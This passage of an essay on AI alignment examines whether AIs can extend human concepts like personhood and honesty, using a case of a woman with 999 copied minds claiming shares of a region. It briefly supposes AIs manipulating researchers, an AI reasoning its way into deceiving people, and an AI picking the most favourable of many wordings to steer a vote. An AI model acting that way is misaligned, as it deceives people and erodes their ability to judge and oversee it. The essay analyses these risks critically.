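Many of the hard questions can also wait. Carlsmith thinks people need to take the next few steps well, but don't need to know in advance how every question about consciousness or ethics should be answered. Early AIs could follow instructions and help with research, including research on how to build AIs that people could trust with subtler questions.

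Under this plan, the inspectors would have to certify that the AI obeys, accepts correction and recognizes flagrant wrongdoing, but not that its concept of a person matches ours in every case. They could test more of this on familiar cases.

### Where the standard rises

Carlsmith limits these reassurances. He doubts that our concepts always have one correct extension. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to decide whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. Different value systems give different answers, and even people who start from the same values could refine them differently. We may still care a great deal that an AI refines them our way, even though we understand that way poorly. Different people may also have different ways, and he treats the choice between them as part of the question of whom an AI should be aligned to.

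If there is no single correct way to extend the concept of human interests to new cases, an AI could reason without error and still reach a verdict we would reject. In the case of copied people, for example, it could arrive at a consistent, irrefutable theory that hardly anyone would accept after living alongside them.

He also concedes that the AI's concepts must be much closer to ours when the stakes are existential and telling right answers from wrong ones takes sophisticated reflection. "Schmonesty", his slightly inhuman version of honesty, differs from honesty mainly in edge cases, and these decisions are edge cases. The AI would then need both a starting concept closer to ours and a more human way of extending it. He notes that the two are hard to separate, because when philosophers disagree about a new case, it may be unclear whether they began with different concepts or reasoned differently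 from the same one.

Carlsmith names early decisions about space colonization and global governance as possible examples. Dividing the region is a small decision of this kind, so by his own standard an AI that made it alone would need a close match. He would prefer to postpone such decisions until AIs can help people make much more progress on human-like reasoning. One possible aid he lists is whole brain emulation, which means running a human mind on a computer. Using it would create easily copied minds before anyone had decided what people owe to copies.

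We can't put off working out what counts as manipulation, because the AIs that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. Carlsmith thinks that AIs systematically manipulating people would be an existential catastrophe. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but we understand other cases poorly, and people disagree about emotional rhetoric, for example. Our ordinary sense of fair persuasion may give little guidance to an AI that can predict how a listener will respond to every sentence, because it has far more influence than any parent, teacher or advertiser.

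### Being able to reason as we would, and being disposed to

Carlsmith expects that, by default, sufficiently advanced AIs will be able to extend concepts as we would. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do so.

Armstrong is less confident about capability. He claims in *Value generalisation theory of change* that strong generalisation is uniquely human and that language models will probably not develop it, though he says his programme does not depend on this. The evidence on current models is mixed. Zhu and Lazar found that models could list most of the considerations that philosophers thought relevant to a dilemma, but Claude did not suspect that the small, pale "fellow" in Armstrong's story was a plucked chicken. Inspectors of a very advanced AI could concentrate on its motives if Carlsmith is right, but if Armstrong is right they would also have to test its ability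 to generalise, using cases it had not read about.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why the disposition might be especially hard to instil. First, there may be objectively good ways to reason in forecasting or safety analysis, which training on many other tasks would also tend to reward, but our way of doing ethics may be particular to us, so other training might not lead an AI towards it. Second, developers can check an AI's short-term forecasts against events and correct its methods, but no event shows whether an ethical verdict was right. Researchers can observe people reaching a consensus, but this does not show that the consensus is correct.

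He proposes training AIs on examples of people extending a principle to a new case they face in practice, not only on academic papers. He would also let AIs reflect on their values in contained settings and study the values they end up with.

Reflection could change an AI's values for the worse. Carlsmith notes that an AI committed to honesty might think further, decide that honesty is misguided and begin to deceive people. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines evolutionary debunking arguments, which could have a similar effect. According to these arguments, evolution shaped our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive, so we have reason to doubt that those beliefs are true. Dale and Saad think that an AI that became misaligned after encountering such arguments would probably be vulnerable to other failures too.

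Someone might argue that an AI should give no weight to a copied mind's fear of deletion. We care about our own survival because evolution favoured animals that protected their bodies, and the copy inherits the fear without having such a body to protect. A person could find no mistake in this argument and still refuse to delete the copy. Inspectors could test whether arguments like this change an AI's verdicts on ordinary killing. They would already know the right answer about ordinary killing, but not about deleting copies.

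### An AI that divides the region

If the AI makes the decision itself and gives equal shares to every claimant, it is not maximizing anything, and Yudkowsky's argument about the AI's own search has little force. But other people are searching for ways to exploit its concept. The woman made 999 copies, perhaps because she expected the AI to count them. If the AI counts streams of experience, the other 999 people will gain by copying themselves too. Once everyone has done so, there are a million claimants and each original controls 0.1% of the region again, with a thousand minds to support on it. Carlsmith argues that a concept need only withstand the optimization an AI applies, but the AI's concept must also withstand a thousand people who have an interest in finding its gaps.

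His advice to postpone hard questions works better than one might expect in this case. If 1,999 claimants exist, each receives 1/1,999 of the region, and if only 1,000 exist, each receives more. The AI can therefore give every original person 1/1,999 at once without deciding about the copies. This uses

$$\frac{1000}{1999} \approx 50\%$$

of the region. It can hold the rest until people have made up their minds, and then either give it to the copies or divide it equally among the originals. The AI would have to refuse to count any copies made after a certain date, or the reserve would attract more of them.

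Half the region is a lot to hold in reserve, and the originals might resent the delay, but a wrong guess would be worse. The arrangement also allows time for reflection, which matters because people took decades to reach even partial agreement about brain death.

The AI would still have to notice that the count was in dispute. If it simply treated the copies as files, it would count 1,000 claimants and have no reason to hold anything back. This favours Armstrong's view that some ability to recognize the limits of our concepts is necessary, although noticing the dispute requires much less than a perfect concept of a person. Postponement also works only because people can divide land and energy. The AI cannot delete a copy only partly while it waits. It could pause her, but people have also not settled whether a fifty-year pause would harm her.

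### An AI that advises

People could instead make the decision themselves and use the AI only as an adviser. Carlsmith thinks a well-behaved AI that was unsure about a philosophical question could often just ask. The AI would then have much less need for a concept that matches ours, because people would be making the judgment. Carlsmith says asking can fail when the case is too complicated for people to understand, when there is no time, or when the AI's explanation itself decides the answer.

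Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates the first difficulty with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts. In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the colonies. In another, they may act, but only in ways that ants can recognize. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies still collapse.

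In a later memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It has no way to ask them, but it decides that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, because ants that could understand it would no longer be like the ants whose wishes the council was trying to respect.

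Conitzer's ant analogy does not yet apply closely to copied minds, because most adults could follow the case of the woman and her 999 copies and argue about it sensibly. Conitzer himself suggests that many alignment researchers have in mind AIs whose lead over us is much smaller than our lead over ants. The analogy would apply more closely if the copies merged and separated thousands of times a second and the AI had to work out which of them had consented.

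The AI's choice of words is a more immediate problem for the copies. Suppose that support for giving them shares averages 45% across wordings of the question that all sound fair, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An AI that could predict the response to 20 such wordings and chose the most favourable would get about 54% on average. Every sentence it used might be true, but in Yudkowsky's terms it would have found a boundary case of "say yes".

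The AI could avoid steering people's answers by choosing a wording at random, or by showing people several wordings and telling them how much the answers differ. Telling them would also influence their answers, but they would at least know that their first reaction was unstable. So even an AI disposed to advise honestly needs a concept of fair presentation close to ours. Plaut's theorem on asking for help takes the mentor's guidance as given, so it offers no protection against an AI that influences that guidance by how it asks.

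It is also unclear whom "us" includes. Suppose the AI puts the division to a vote. If the copies may vote, the woman and her copies have 1,000 of the 1,999 votes, a majority of one. If they may not, the other 999 people can outvote her. The AI has to know whether the copies should vote before it can use a vote to determine whether they have a claim. Giving the woman and her copies one vote between them, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest the law might do, also settles the outcome in advance, because the other 999 people can outvote them.

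Asking people can therefore replace part of a matching concept, but the AI still needs an acceptable idea of who should answer and what a fair question is. Legislators could decide who votes and how the question is worded before any copying took place, since people already know that the issue may arise. They could not do this for a new kind of mind that only the AI had thought of.
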